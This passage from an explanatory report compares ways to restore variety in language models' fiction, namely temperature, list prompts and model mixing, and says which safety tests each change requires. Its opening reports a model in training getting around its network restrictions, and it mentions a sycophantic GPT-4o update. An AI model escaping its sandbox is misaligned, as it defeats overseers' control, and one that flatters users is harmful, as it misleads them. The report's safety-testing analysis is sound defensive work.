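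Security failures can also hold up development. On September 20, a model in training found a way around its network restrictions, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A small developer fine-tuning an open model for fiction would face nothing comparable, but would have fewer people to run the tests.

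Requiring every test for every change could make users less safe. OpenAI reduced the harm from its sycophantic GPT-4o update by changing the system prompt two days after it finished releasing the update, and then restored older weights that it had already tested and used. If both steps had needed every test first, the sycophantic model would have stayed in use while the tests ran.

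## Getting variety from prompts and sampling instead of new weights

Changing only the prompt or the sampling settings avoids another training run and the risk that new weights will weaken refusals. Developers can also limit the change to requests for fiction and undo it within minutes. Many people who build on commercial models have no access to the weights anyway. The variety these methods can produce depends on how much remains in the weights and whether a prompt or setting can bring it out.

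### Raising the temperature

A temperature above 1 gives unlikely answers a larger share of the probability. Suppose post-training has left a model with three possible answers to a request for a lighthouse story:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock plot about a storm | 98.9% | 88.3% | 60.6% |
| Garbled text | 1% | 8.9% | 24.2% |
| Original plot about a dead lamp | 0.1% | 2.8% | 15.3% |

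At temperature 2, the original plot is 28 times as likely as before, but garbled text is still about three times as likely as the plot. Temperature never changes how the answers rank by probability, so if training has made a good plot less likely than an error, the error remains more likely at every setting. Top-p sampling does not solve this, because at temperature 2 a top-p of 0.95 would keep the garbled text and discard the original plot.

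Real systems also apply the temperature at every token, and unsuitable tokens usually far outnumber suitable ones. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token rises to 9% at temperature 1.5 and 50% at temperature 2. As the temperature rose, the text would become incoherent long before a plot that training had made very unlikely became common.

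Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how strongly a finished model can favor one answer. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B, a gap of 14.75 between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. Without the instruction the gap was only 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model favor one answer more strongly. Producing the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B.

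They also tried several temperatures on 13 opinion-survey questions and compared the model's answers with those of real respondents using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 0.479 to 0.463. Temperature is more useful when a model still gives several good answers similar probabilities, as with the five lighthouse openings at the start, but such a model has less need for added variety.

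### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose alongside their account of typicality bias, changes the prompt instead. Their example prompt is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The model might give the first joke a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25. A program can then draw one joke from the list using those probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

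The most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke. If the prompt asks for five jokes, the most likely reply is a list of five different ones, because repeating the same joke would be a poor answer. The model can therefore produce variety while still giving its most typical kind of reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories, jokes, simulated conversations, open-ended questions and generating training data. In creative writing, it made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did. More capable models showed larger gains. They report that the method did not reduce safety or factual accuracy in their tests.

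Doubling diversity can still leave it well below the base model's, because the starting point is so low. The same gain would raise the mean embedding distance of the Olmo 3 Think model's stories from 0.20 to between 0.32 and 0.42, short of the base model's 0.54. This is a rough estimate, since the gain may differ between models and measures.

The probabilities may not be the important part of the Verbalized Sampling prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that only asks for all the answers at once. The table shows coverage scores on simple questions when the models could give up to 100 answers.

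| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers at once | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| All answers at once, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from asking for a list. That does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' main result, because they compared the method with a request for a single answer. The answers were short, however, and the results could differ for a list of stories.

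Lists also cost more, because a user who wants one 500-word story pays for 2,500 words if the model writes five and the program keeps one. It is cheaper to ask for five one-line premises, pick one and have the model write only that story. Some variety may be lost when the model turns the premise into a story, as it was when DivPO's much more varied keywords led to only slightly more varied stories.

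### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

Jang and colleagues offer an explanation for why lists work. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split, and asked for one answer per call, 200 times. They then asked it to give the whole distribution in a single call, either as a list of examples or as probabilities. In a second test, they compared the model's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real people. Here the one-answer-per-call method used 100 calls per question, each describing a different person for the model to imitate. The figures are total variation distances.

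| Method | Five stated targets | 100 survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Whole distribution in one call | 0.03 | 0.22 |

In the first column, the prompt stated the target, so a model could describe it almost perfectly by copying. The survey questions are a better test, because the model had to supply the proportions itself. Its description was still less than half as far from the human answers as its samples were. When the researchers repeated 100 of the person-and-question pairs 50 times each, 57 pairs produced the same answer every time.

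They also ran Verbalized Sampling on the survey questions. Its distance was 0.23, not significantly different from the 0.22 for their own description prompt. The two prompts have the same structure, so Verbalized Sampling seems to work because it replaces a task that post-trained models do badly with one they do better.

Step-by-step reasoning did not fix the sampling. In one version, GPT-4o had to write a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always chose A. A program that samples from the model's stated probabilities avoids this problem, because ordinary software can generate good random numbers.

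Lists requested separately can also be nearly identical. When Jang and colleagues asked for ten lists of 20 samples, the items came in almost the same order every time, with rank correlations of about 0.97 or higher. Independent draws would not produce that, and the model had instead composed one representative list and repeated it. If the same happens with story ideas, a user who asks for five ideas on Monday and five more on Tuesday may get the same five. Jang and colleagues did not test long answers, so it is uncertain how often this happens in fiction.

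Rewording the prompt between calls can make the answers more varied. On five open-ended questions, such as a person's occupation or main source of news, the researchers used a randomly chosen paraphrase for each call. Across four small models, this raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Paraphrases helped most where the original answers were most repetitive, and lowered entropy in the two cases where answers were already the most varied. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists related methods from other groups that prompt in several languages or use random strings as a source of variation.

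The title of Jang and colleagues' paper is too strong for some newer models. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, but GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. GPT-5.4 still missed three of the five target distributions by more than 0.2. Describing its answers first helps a model less if it already samples well, so developers need to measure the benefit for each model.

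### Combining a base model with a post-trained one

A developer with access to both versions of a model can use the base model for variety and the post-trained one for reliability. BACo, which supplied the training texts for CREATIVEINSTRUCT, does this by taking the next token from the base model when the entropy of the next-token probabilities is high. A name or a turn in the plot might come from the base model, and the grammar around it from the post-trained one.

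Sahu and colleagues compared BACo with the post-trained model alone on story prompts. Each cell lists the post-trained model's figure first and BACo's second.

| Model | Vendi score | Mean embedding distance | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.91 → 3.50 | 0.309 → 0.255 | 3.69 → 3.31 | 3.99 → 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68 → 3.20 | 0.290 → 0.348 | 4.18 → 4.10 | 4.26 → 3.82 |
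| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.36 → 2.57 | 0.250 → 0.259 | 4.54 → 4.35 | 4.91 → 4.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.26 → 2.97 | 0.399 → 0.265 | 3.50 → 3.64 | 3.36 → 3.68 |

Variety increased on both measures for the two Qwen2.5 models and decreased on both for Qwen3 8B. The measures gave conflicting results for Llama, possibly because they use different embeddings. Coherence and relevance fell for three of the four models, although a reward model trained on human preferences scored BACo's writing higher for all except Llama. Sahu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so these figures may understate BACo's performance. They say BACo increases diversity while maintaining quality, but their table only partly supports this.

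Running two models also takes twice the computation of running one, according to Sahu and colleagues, and both sets of weights have to be in memory at once. At two bytes per weight, a pair of 8-billion-parameter models needs about 32 gigabytes instead of 16. Some developers also do not release their base models, which is why Sahu and colleagues could not test BACo on Qwen3 32B.

### Why the Olmo 3 study seems to disagree

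Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is generating text. Read literally, this contradicts the results for Verbalized Sampling. But their only experiment on this point had the Think models skip their written reasoning, and it measured how much separate answers to the same prompt differed. They also cite Verine and colleagues, who found that changing the temperature cannot recover variety lost in training.

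Zhang and colleagues changed what the prompt asked for and compared the answers with those from a direct request. Separate answers to an ordinary prompt may stay alike whether or not the model reasons first, even though asking for a list brings out alternatives that the same weights can still produce. *PRISM* (2026), a later paper on sampling diversity, cites the Olmo 3 study for the more cautious claim that training data and learned weights, not only decoding settings, can cause a loss of diversity.

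Jang and colleagues' results support both parts of this explanation. In OLMo 2, the previous generation of these models, the sampling error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR, so training did cause the damage. Yet the post-trained Llama model they tested could still list samples in the right proportions, with an error of 0.10 or less on every target. Researchers could test this for fiction by running Verbalized Sampling on each Olmo 3 checkpoint and comparing the variety and quality of the stories with the base model's.

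### Which safety tests are still needed

Changing the prompt or sampling settings can make rare answers more common even if the weights stay the same. A safety score therefore applies only to the checkpoint, prompt and sampling settings used in the test. The developer can reuse more of the earlier safety testing than after retraining, but how much depends on the change.

| What changes | What the developer can probably reuse | What needs new measurements |
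|---|---|---|
| Temperature or top-p | Dangerous-capability results, if the tests sampled widely | Refusals and harmful content, up to the highest setting users can choose |
| Prompt | Dangerous-capability results, if the tests tried many prompts | Refusals with the new prompt, every item in a list, and filter error rates |
| Model mix | Threat analysis and test questions | Almost all behaviour, measured on the combined system |

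New prompts and sampling settings cannot add knowledge to the weights, so capability results are the easiest to carry over. But new prompts and settings can still bring out knowledge that an earlier test missed. If the original testers asked each question once, a method that produces many different attempts might find a dangerous answer they never saw. Testers could check for this with a short screen using the new method.

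A list of stories is more likely to contain unsafe material than a single story. If each story has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, about 1 in 200 lists of five will include an unsafe one. A grader that labels the whole reply at once could miss a single bad item, so developers should check each item separately. Zhang and colleagues' safety results suggest that asking for a list need not weaken refusals, but they don't cover every model or prompt wording.

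Combining models needs the most testing, because a base model has not been through the training that teaches refusals. Entropy-based switching could cause trouble when the post-trained model is least certain to refuse. Suppose that model is 99% likely to begin its reply to a plainly dangerous request with a refusal. Its entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the program uses it to generate that token. On a borderline request, it might be 60% likely to refuse and 40% likely to help. The entropy is now 0.97 bits, and the program may switch to the base model. This is an inference from how the system works, not a measured failure, but testing the two models separately would not reveal it. Base models can also reproduce memorised books more readily, so the developer should test the combined system for copying too.

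A developer can reduce testing by using these methods only for creative requests and sending everything else to the ordinary system. The refusal tests should then include dangerous requests disguised as fiction, since those are the most likely to reach the more varied system.
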